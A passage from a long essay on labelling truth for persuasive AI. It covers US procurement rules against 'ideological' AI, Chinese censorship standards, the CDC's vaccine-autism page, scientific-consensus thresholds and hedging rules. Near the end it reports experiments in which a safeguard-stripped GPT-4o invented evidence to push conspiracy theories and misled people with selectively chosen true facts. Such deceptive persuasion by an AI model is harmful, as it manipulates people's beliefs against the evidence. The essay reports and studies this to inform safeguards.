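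The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

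An agency that wants more information can ask about the model's hidden instructions for handling contradictory information. The agency can also request the results of political bias tests, such as Anthropic's paired prompts, and a list of changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) where possible.

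The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

The memo requires disclosure, the first condition for a legitimate persuader, and in that respect it improves on what companies volunteer. But vendors only have to give these documents to the agency, so a citizen who consults its chatbot may never see them.

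### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, then had to write contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in some ways. It named DEI as a dogma again and left out the exception for judgments that users request or can see, so even an openly disclosed slant could have breached the contract.

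The draft also let the government use its own benchmarks to test models at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", without having to show vendors its questions or methods. Vendors had to evaluate their models against "verified factual sources", but the draft did not say who would verify them. When asked, vendors also had to implement the budget office's later directives on AI as fully as possible. A new budget director could therefore have changed the standard mid-contract.

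Another law firm's analysis, Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, points out that the draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. As state laws increasingly require, some companies test whether their models treat demographic groups differently, and the government could have called those tests ideological.

GSA published a second draft in June 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that this version no longer named DEI but was stricter about compliance, because contractors now had to "ensure" it rather than just make an effort. GSA received more than 75 comments on the draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir thought it irrational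 to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does on its platform. The trade coalition CGP (2026) wrote that most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model and cannot guarantee that it is neutral.

These companies had a commercial interest in looser terms, but their technical point was good. Fulay and colleagues found that training on ordinary facts could give a model a political lean, so even a developer that kept politics out of its training data could not guarantee neutrality.

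GSA issued its final version at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets it use new contract terms before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause effective 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI follows the principles | Ensure that the AI follows the principles | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
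| Ideological slant | Bans it and names DEI | Bans it without naming DEI | Drops the ban |
| Government's power to suspend the model | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | At any time |

The contractor's duty became lighter, but the government gained broader power to suspend a model and kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". A contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers noticeably more biased or less truthful. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the order's value toward the cost of removing the model.

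A later article, *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

The Pentagon kept the original principles. In a memo of 20 October 2026, it told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them template wording they can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon could therefore face a ban on ideological dogmas in one contract but not the other.

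### Duties, gaps and enforcement

Vendors must now hand over the documents specified in the budget office's memo. Under GSA's clause, they must also make reasonable efforts towards accuracy, have their models indicate uncertainty, and report changes for the worse. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It also does not require agencies to apply the rules to models they obtain free under an open-source licence.

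GSA's clause gives the government a right to test for truthfulness, which requires a list of questions and correct answers. Nobody has announced who will write that list, which sources they will use or how a vendor could correct a mistake in it, though these details matter most for truth labels. "Ideological content" is also undefined. A vendor can dispute a termination under ordinary contract law, but the executive order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot has a fact wrong has no case under it.

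Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of issuing policies and contract language. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its mandatory policy in May, and the Pentagon issued its templates in October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause to its standing supply contracts on 6 November. Neither these documents nor the trade press's reports on them mention an agency that has suspended a model or ended a contract because of the principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

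The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the policy has had no effect. A developer that fears losing federal customers can adjust its model before anyone complains, and outsiders would see only the adjusted model.

### The case for the policy, and the case against it

The order bases its argument on the government's duty as a buyer. It says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models, but that agencies must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. One of its examples, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, resembles Gemini's pictures from 2024. A government has as much right as any other customer to refuse an inaccurate product. The order also directs the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply in different ways.

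Critics mostly object to the vagueness. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, greeted the final clause with "Hallelujah" and told Will that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought it reasonable to test models for bias. But she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final text much less harmful than the drafts, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret its accuracy and objectivity requirement broadly.

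That warning should worry the policy's supporters too. A later president could leave the clause unchanged and appoint testers who regard opposition to DEI as the ideology to test for. Anyone who would object to those testers has a reason to want published definitions now.

American free speech law treats a general ban on falsehoods very differently from a government purchase. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The leading opinion invoked the Ministry of Truth from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which Evans and colleagues also mention. Governments can punish particular kinds of falsehood, such as fraud and perjury, but a general law against blatant AI falsehoods would face a serious challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court reasoned that a state may not override a platform's content choices just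 to produce what officials consider a better ideological balance.

The government has much more freedom when it buys AI. It can decide what its own chatbots tell the public, just as it can decide what to print in its leaflets. But it may not use its money to control what a recipient says outside the work it funds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy against prostitution. By analogy, an agency could probably require a particular answer in the model it rents, but not in the version the company sells to everyone else.

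That line may be hard to maintain in practice. Developers usually build one underlying model for all their customers, so they may find it cheaper to train that model to satisfy the government than to maintain a separate government version. Courts have also not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does.

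### China's approved answers

China regulates AI services offered to the public, regardless of who buys them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, as well as false and harmful information. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version only calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. GSA softened its requirement in a similar way three years later. Both changes were probably made because no developer could guarantee compliance.

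A technical standard from February 2024 turned these values into a test. It required providers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and to check that at least 90% of sampled answers were acceptable. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list, but no more than 5% of those on another, which covered subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A model therefore had to give an acceptable account of Chinese history rather than refuse to discuss it.

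In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, as a Japanese scientist.

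The regulations may not explain the whole difference. Chinese models are trained partly on websites that the state has censored for decades, so a developer with no instructions might have built a model with similar gaps. But the Chinese models held back more when the questions were in English too, which suggests that developers' choices also played a part.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This fits Pan and Xu's finding, but here the US government judged which of a rival government's claims were inaccurate or misleading. Independent researchers' judgments would be more convincing.

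Evans and colleagues would worry about any rule that stops an AI from expressing an opinion no matter what caveats it attaches. This warning sign distinguishes the Chinese system from the American one. A Chinese chatbot cannot safely tell the public that soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in Beijing in June 1989, even if it adds that the authorities dispute this. GSA's clause contains no such prohibition, and an American company that dislikes the government's terms can give up the contract and keep its other customers. The American system could still develop the same fault if officials used the tests for "ideological content" to punish particular conclusions, however carefully a model qualified them.

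### A label tied to an official web page

A government can also change what models present as true without regulating them, by rewriting a source they rely on. Until November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November it changed its web page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The large studies that had found no link had not changed, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the revision.

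The new wording comes close to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. No study can rule out every possible effect on every child, so the same sentence would be true of nearly any food or medicine. The page also kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. According to a note, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chairman of the Senate's health committee. A program labeling the claim would have marked it true or unsupported, depending on whether it used the heading or the next few lines.

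Suppose a developer had labelled the claim "true" in 2024, citing the CDC. If its system followed the CDC's current position, the label would have changed as soon as the CDC's position did, and a persuader that had been reassuring parents would have stopped or begun to raise doubts. Freezing the label in 2024 would have kept it correct, but freezing labels in April 2020 would have preserved the WHO's mistake about airborne spread. Checking several official bodies would have helped with the vaccine claim, since the WHO's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that the evidence showed no causal link. It would have helped less in 2020, when many health agencies shared the WHO's assumptions about droplets.

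A label based on the studies would not have changed in November 2025, because the studies did not change. But the developer would need people competent to read the studies, and would have to defend its label against the government's health agency.

Suppose a federal contractor rents the health department a chatbot to answer parents' questions, and the chatbot tells them that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. That answer would meet the contract's requirement to prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry. But if an official had copied the answers for the government's truthfulness test from the CDC's page, the chatbot would fail, and the department could suspend it at any time, which could be expensive for the contractor. The contractor could argue about the science or quietly train the model to tell parents that the question is open. If it used one model for all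 its customers, parents who had never visited a government website would get the same false balance.

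## Should the advantage be limited to well-settled facts?

A developer could avoid many of these disputes by giving its AI a persuasive advantage only on settled claims, which nearly all competent investigators accept. The AI would still argue better for evolution than against it. On the minimum wage, it would either argue each side equally well when asked or just give information. Rawls's rule about uncontroversial science and the consensus conditions in Anthropic's and Google's rules work similarly, although nobody wrote them for an AI trained to persuade.

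Evans and colleagues recommend a similar limit for AI in general. They think truthfulness standards should mainly target severe falsehoods, which any well-informed person would judge to be obviously far from the truth. An AI can avoid these if it can detect gaps in its knowledge, and they suspect that avoiding them would prevent much of the harm from AI lies. The limit makes even more sense for a persuader, because labels on settled claims are the most likely to clear the k/(1 + k) threshold.

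"Equally well" needs a definition. Suppose an AI puts the same effort into both sides of the minimum wage question, makes no false statements, and moves listeners 6 points towards one answer but 4 towards the other. The first side may have better evidence. To equalise the results, the developer would have to train the AI to argue the first side badly or oversell the second. Equal effort is a better standard, and a developer can check it by comparing the length, sourcing and accuracy of the two arguments. The 2-point gap would remain, though, and nobody could tell from its size whether it came from the evidence or from a bias in training.

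### Two tests of whether a claim is settled

Evans and colleagues would count a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. This test covers history and everyday facts as well as science, and a careful amateur counts as an investigator. But the test doesn't specify how large a "vast majority" must be, and a labeller could judge an investigation thorough only if it reached the right answer, which would exclude a flat-earther who has spent ten years on the subject.

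In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the first chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. This test would spare labellers from evaluating the scientific evidence directly, a task Vickers thinks is too much for any one person.

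He has also tried to measure agreement. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed. The figure had been 95.2% halfway through the survey, so a labeller who applied the 95% rule mechanically would have marked the claim settled then and unsettled at the end.

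Ongoing scientific dispute can explain hardly any of the shortfall. A lack of expertise does not explain it either, since physicists agreed about as often as everyone else. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, and that others may have tended to pick the first option listed, "strongly disagree". One participant objected that although a virus triggers COVID-19, lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it. An earlier trial went worse, and Coda Story reports that a question in it about the colour of grass started an argument over whether colour exists outside the mind.

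A developer can easily misuse the 95% figure by treating every claim that falls short as contested. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Vickers stresses that meeting his conditions is enough to make a claim safe to rely on, but that a claim that doesn't meet them may be just as true. For those claims, he suggests checking whether specialists still debate the matter at their conferences, where they do not debate, for example, whether a virus causes COVID-19.

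### Why 95% agreement is not a 95% chance of truth

The 95% figure is the share of scientists who agree with a claim. In *When is a Fact a Fact?*, an interview with Jana Bacevic, Vickers explains that he chose it because no scientific community ever reaches 100% agreement. How likely the claim is to be true depends on why the scientists agree.

Suppose 100 specialists each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make up their minds independently. If 95 give one answer and 5 the other, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a trillion trillion. But if the 95 all took their answer from one textbook, and the textbook has a 70% chance of being right, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the textbook alone. Vickers's second condition, diversity, is meant to exclude such cases.

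His main evidence is historical. He says that no claim meeting both conditions has ever been overturned. The book lists 30 examples of established facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. If those 30 were a random sample of qualifying claims, and all of them were true, the usual statistical calculation would rule out only error rates above about 10%. With 300 claims, all true, that limit would fall to about 1%. Far more than 30 claims must qualify, but nobody has counted them. Many scientific communities also became large and international only in the past century, so later scientists have not had long to overturn what those communities agreed on.

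### The challenge from past revolutions

In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the fundamental laws of physics were so firmly established that the chance of anyone replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum mechanics soon replaced them. The historian Naomi Oreskes concludes from such cases that "scientific truths are perishable", though she still thinks people should trust science.

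Vickers answers in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* that later instruments have repeatedly confirmed what a solid scientific consensus already held. Geologists agreed that continents drift before satellites could measure the movement, and chemists agreed on the structure of benzene before microscopes could show it. This is good evidence for trusting such a consensus, because the instruments could have shown that the scientists were wrong. It is weaker evidence for trusting claims that no instrument can check, such as claims about what employment would have been if a state had not raised its minimum wage.

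He also recommends careful wording. A labeller should prefer modest claims to whole theories, because a modest claim can remain true when the theory around it is revised. Researchers may revise their account of how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. Physicists no longer treat Newton's theory as the final account of gravity, but they still accept that the planets orbit the Sun.

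Vickers's reply about Michelson's own generation is weaker. He argues that nineteenth-century physicists do not count because nearly all of them were wealthy white men from a few Western countries. In a generally favourable review, *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Branch (2024) notes that Vickers admits this may look like a "cheap" escape, and agrees that it does. The condition is supposed to concern perspectives, which Vickers never defines. He can require as much diversity as he likes, but Branch points out that requiring more makes the criterion less interesting. It also makes the criterion less useful to a labeller, who cannot tell whether today's economists are diverse enough.

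A more workable version would require agreement among people who study the question by different methods. In the late nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's rate of cooling to calculate that the planet was probably between 20 and 40 million years old. Many physicists were impressed, but many geologists thought rocks and fossils needed far longer to form. A panel of only physicists might have marked Kelvin's figure "settled", but a panel that included geologists would not have.

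An even bigger problem is that nobody polled the scientists of the past. Most ulcer specialists in 1980 blamed stomach acid, but we can only guess whether 95% of them would have called that an established fact. The claim that no qualifying consensus has ever failed depends on many such guesses.

Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, asks why agreement among scientists should indicate truth, since they may simply be following one another. Vickers accepts that danger and relies on the historical record. Alai adds that some theories earn agreement through risky predictions. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the position of Neptune to within 1 degree, and a random guess would have succeeded about once in 180 tries. Alai infers that the assumptions behind the prediction had only a 1 in 180 chance of being false, but that chance also depends on how plausible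 they were beforehand. He also allows that such a success may show only that a theory is partly true. A labeller can still use the idea by giving more weight to agreement on claims that have passed tests they could easily have failed.

### Six claims

The table applies these ideas to six claims. The treatments are judgements, and some of them are debatable.

| Claim | Agreement among investigators | Public dispute | Value content | Treatment |
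|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old | Nearly unanimous | Some religious groups reject it | None | Argue for it |
| Human activity has caused most of the recent global warming | Nearly unanimous among active climate researchers | Strong and mostly political | None in the claim, much in climate policy | Argue for the claim, and only inform about policy |
| Vaccines do not cause autism | Nearly unanimous | Strong, and includes leading American officials | None | Argue for it |
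| The Ottoman government committed genocide against the Armenians | Large majority | The Turkish government denies it | Some, because "genocide" also condemns | Argue that the deportations and killings happened, and report the majority view on the word |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | Divided | Strong | None in the claim, much in wage policy | Argue either side with equal effort on request, or only inform |
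| COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Most lean against it, but few are certain | Strong | None, though blame depends on the answer | Inform, and report which way specialists lean |

Whether the climate claim meets the 95% mark depends on which scientists are counted. According to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, 91.1% of Earth scientists in a 2019 survey agreed that humans are causing global warming, up from 80% in 2009, but agreement was 100% among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years. Lynas and colleagues (2021) examined 3,000 randomly chosen climate papers and found four that expressed doubt, though papers that took no position did not count against the consensus.

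Counting only specialists is usually sensible, but a narrow field may attract people who already believe its conclusions, and then their agreement is weak evidence, as it is among flat-earthers. Opinion in neighbouring fields is a useful check. Hoptown Chronicle's *Meteorologists and economic geologists join other earth scientists* reports that agreement on human-caused warming among economic geologists, many of whom study oil and minerals for a living, rose from 47% to 84.1% in ten years. The claim has also passed a risky test. Climate scientists predicted in the 1960s that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both, and later measurements matched the prediction.

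The claim that vaccines do not cause autism remains settled because the evidence has stayed much the same, even as the public dispute has grown. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the CDC revised its page again in July but still said the claim lacked an evidence base. In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that President Trump had blamed vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to childhood vaccination, although Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

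The Armenian case is easier to handle if the deaths are separated from the question of intent. Historians have documented that the Ottoman authorities deported Armenians during the First World War and that, by most estimates, between 600,000 and 1.5 million died or were killed. "Genocide" also requires an intent to destroy the group. The International Association of Genocide Scholars affirmed in 1997 that the events were genocide, and most historians of the subject agree, but a few, such as Guenter Lewy, accept the mass deaths and dispute the intent. Turkish prosecutors have brought charges against writers who used the word, so a poll of historians in Turkey would be hard to interpret.

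The genocide claim would probably count as settled under Evans and colleagues' test. Vickers designed his test for science, and nobody has run a suitable survey of historians, so a cautious developer might not have the AI argue for the word "genocide" itself. The developer still shouldn't have the AI argue both sides equally well, because that would treat a government's denial as equal to the conclusion of most scholars.

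Economists disagree about the minimum wage. In 2013 the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether a federal minimum of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed, and most of the others were uncertain. Vickers tells Bacevic that strong consensus is rare throughout the social sciences, partly because people dispute what the terms mean.

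Specialists agree more about the origin of COVID-19 than about the minimum wage, but less than about the settled claims. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 specialists, who on average put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. Fewer than 15% of those invited took part, so the averages are rough. But they are far from 50–50, and an AI that presented the two explanations as equally likely would misrepresent what specialists think.

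### Someone still has to draw the line

As with Rawls's rule, the labeller keeps its power but uses it earlier, when deciding which claims are settled. A survey of experts at least lets outsiders check that decision. A climate sceptic can inspect the survey question, the invitation list and the response rate, and can repeat the survey with a different list.

Surveys of scientists can cover only a few claims. Linköping University (2025), which took part in the COVID-19 survey, reports that the survey network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers but was still looking for permanent funding. Even if the network ran one survey a week, it would cover 52 claims a year. Developers' own staff or AI would have to extend those results to thousands of related claims, and would therefore make most of the decisions about which claims count as settled.

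A developer could also follow the rule and still use its AI to sway people on a contested question. Nearly every economist would accept that a minimum wage of $100 an hour would destroy many jobs. Suppose an AI argued for that claim as persuasively as it could whenever a user mentioned a minimum wage of $15. It would be promoting a settled claim, but many users would come away more worried about $15, so its choice of topic would be a form of paltering. To catch this, a developer would have to test whether conversations about settled claims also change people's minds about related contested ones.

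### Manufactured doubt

Interested parties can try to stop a claim from counting as settled. In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and turned to a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. The committee they set up paid real scientists, often to study other possible causes of disease. A 1969 Brown & Williamson document summarized the strategy as "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

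A test of expert agreement is harder to defeat this way than a test of public opinion, but if the threshold is strict, a small number of specialists can change the result. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and 980 of 1,000 specialists accept that smoking causes cancer. An industry could bring agreement below 95% by funding 32 new specialists who reject the claim, or by persuading 31 of the 980 to say "probably". An AI would then have to stop arguing that smoking causes cancer, even though nobody had found any evidence against it.

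A developer can guard against this by ignoring small changes in the count. A settled claim would lose its status only if critics produced new evidence that independent specialists considered important. The developer could also publish who pays the people in the survey, and give less weight to those with a direct financial interest in the answer. It would have to apply this rule equally to scientists paid by vaccine manufacturers. These safeguards would also make real mistakes, such as the one about ulcers, last longer.

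People can also make a question seem more settled than it is. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who helped to organise it, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal did not publish a fuller account of his interests until more than a year later. A labeller who took the statement as a measure of scientific opinion would have marked the question as settled far too early. An anonymous survey would have been a better guide, because scientists could have answered without taking a public position.

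### False balance outside the line

Equal treatment of unsettled claims can mislead people as badly as a wrong label. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found in *Balance as Bias* that about 53% of the articles on global warming sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. The reporters were following a professional norm of fairness. In an experiment by Dixon and Clarke (2013), people who read an article that balanced claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism became less certain that there was no link and more likely to think experts were divided.

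The two-class rule also has a sharp cutoff. An AI would argue as well as it could for a claim with 95% agreement but treat a claim with 94% as an open debate. A developer could soften this by having the AI report how opinion divides on every unsettled claim, and argue equally well for each side only when specialists really are split. For example, the AI would tell users that most specialists lean towards a natural origin for COVID-19, but wouldn't try to persuade users of it.

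This solution needs a good estimate of expert opinion, and often there isn't one. For the genocide claim, there is an association's resolution and a large literature, but no figure for the percentage of historians who agree. The AI would have to say "most historians", and a Turkish official could reasonably ask how it knew.

### The claims that matter most

People may need the most help with questions that nobody has settled. In Forethought's essay, Finnveden writes that if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of AI taking over, his estimate of that risk would fall by more than half. This is one of his main reasons for wanting AI to improve people's beliefs. Experts disagree widely about that risk, though, so under the settled-facts rule an AI could explain the arguments but not push anyone towards or away from Finnveden's view.

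If he is right, that is a real drawback, but critics of his view would call it a benefit. A developer that let its AI campaign on AI risk would also be campaigning about its own industry.

The rule also leaves an AI more to do than the objection suggests. The link between HIV and AIDS was already settled when Mbeki questioned it. Vaccines and climate change still divide the public, though the main facts about both are settled. The rule helps much less with economic policy, where an AI could correct a few popular errors but would have to stay neutral on many of the questions that decide elections.

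### Labels that go out of date

If Vickers is right, settled claims rarely turn out to be false, so an old list will mostly go wrong by leaving things out. An AI with a list from 1990 would have treated the cause of ulcers as an open question long after the evidence was clear. New facts can also become settled quickly. Scientists agreed within weeks that a virus caused COVID-19, which no list from 2019 would have included.

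A developer could keep its labels in a dated public list that the AI consults during a conversation, so that staff could change an entry in minutes. But a model trained over thousands of conversations to argue for a claim may still favour it after the entry changes, so the developer would need to test the model again and perhaps retrain it.

### Hedging instead of taking sides

Evans and colleagues' rule against overconfident statements would instead allow a suitably hedged view on any question, even a settled one. An AI could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. It could also state a view while warning that the official judges of truth would probably call it false. In April 2020, an AI under this rule could have told people that the virus seemed to be airborne, even if its evaluators had relied on the WHO.

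An AI can give a probability without hedging. In one example, an AI announces that it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. That is a confident statement because it implies that there is little point in looking further. A suitable hedge encourages people to consult other sources.

An AI that hedges its conclusions can still be useful on the minimum wage. It could report every survey of economists and summarise the main studies. It might pick its facts selectively, so Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as "Would a day of independent research significantly change my mind?" These questions help only if the AI answers them truthfully.

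They also foresee two weaknesses. The first is that users could come to ignore caveats, as almost everybody ignores terms of service. They expect irritated users to prefer an AI that hedges less, but a developer that faces penalties for overconfidence and none for excessive caution may well accept irritating some users. The second weakness is that skilled deception may work despite the caveats. As a remedy, they would consider requiring an AI that disagrees with the consensus to state what the consensus is.

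The rule has a further problem when the AI is trying to persuade, because it governs what the AI says and not what the listener ends up believing. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even when its individual statements were mostly accurate, and a series of properly hedged statements might do the same. A developer could measure how confident listeners are after a conversation and penalise the AI if they are more confident than the evidence justifies, but someone would have to decide how much confidence the evidence justifies.

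The hedging rule would still give the truth some advantage. An AI could say flatly that vaccines do not cause autism, but it would have to add caveats to the opposite claim, which should make that claim less persuasive. On the minimum wage, both sides would need caveats, so neither would gain. A mistake about whether a question is settled would also do less damage than under the settled-facts rule, since it would change how firmly the AI could speak and not which side it argued for. The size of the advantage would depend on how much attention listeners pay to caveats, and it could be close to zero if they ignore them.

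## Can a model favour the truth without anyone ruling on the disputed question?

A rule about caveats still needs someone to decide which questions are settled. A developer could instead regulate only how the model argues, letting it take either side of any question as long as its statements are accurate and its reasoning is sound. If the true side has better evidence, it should win more listeners, and nobody would have to label the conclusion true or false. Scott Alexander expected honest debate to favour the truth in the same way.

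One user might ask a model to argue that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs, and another might ask it to argue the opposite. The model would make each case as well as the facts allow. The developer would need to label statements such as "teenage employment in the state fell by 2% that year" as true or false, but not the disputed claim itself. This method would favour the truth only to the extent that the wrong position is harder to defend without false statements.

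### Arguing for conspiracies without lying

Costello and colleagues measured this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with a random half and against it with the rest, and everyone rated it again.

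In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. In the second, they gave the same prompts to the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker scored its claims from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for | Accuracy of claims against / for |
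|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 1,092 | 12.1 points | 13.7 points | 79 / 70 |
| Standard model, lying allowed | 814 | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 89 / 77 |
| Standard model, accurate arguments only | 818 | 11.2 points | 4.8 points | 91 / 90 |

These figures are from January 2026 and differ slightly from those in the revised paper. When GPT-4o could lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as against one, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant in the first experiment began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The model told them about supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests, and they finished 99% sure. Participants also rated the model's arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one.

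Even then, arguing for the truth had one advantage, which was that it moved more people by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 8% when it argued in favour.

The accuracy instruction made GPT-4o less than half as effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely affected how well it refuted them. The model already had enough information to avoid many of its falsehoods once the researchers asked it to, even though nobody gave it a list of true claims.

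### Refusals and hidden rulings

Part of the improvement came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it had instructions to promote a theory accurately, GPT-4o failed to do so. It often began by supporting the theory and then turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. The overall rise of 4.8 points therefore implies a rise of about 8 points in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory:

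(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) / 0.85 ≈ 8

So roughly half of the gap between the two directions came from these reversals.

A model that changes sides has decided which conclusion is true, so its developer has made it a labeller, even if nobody intended that. Changing sides is welcome when the theory is false, but the same habit might lead a model to refuse to argue one side of the minimum wage question because its training had left it with an opinion.

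The researchers also made two judgements about truth. They relied on an AI to grade the accuracy of the claims, though errors in those grades would not change what the participants believed. They also assumed that conspiracy theories could stand in for falsehoods, which matters more because a model that simply favoured official accounts would have produced much the same results as one that favoured the truth.

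Researchers could distinguish the two by testing conspiracies that really happened, such as the tobacco companies' effort to deceive the public about smoking. If the instruction favours the truth, it should make GPT-4o better at arguing that the conspiracy happened than that it didn't.

### Misleading people with true facts

Accurate claims can still mislead. The model that promoted conspiracy theories under the accuracy instruction raised belief in them by 8.2 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found something similar with AI-written articles. Fabricated stories changed readers' opinions a lot, but no more than true statements picked from mainstream news to favour one side.

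This kind of paltering can reverse a listener's conclusion. Suppose there are 20 equally important facts about a claim, of which 12 support it and 8 count against it. A listener starts with even odds, then doubles them for each supporting fact she hears and halves them for each opposing one. After all 20, her odds are 2^(12 − 8), or 16 to 1 in favour, a probability of 94%. If a persuader tells her only the 8 opposing facts, her odds are 256 to 1 against, a probability below 0.5%.

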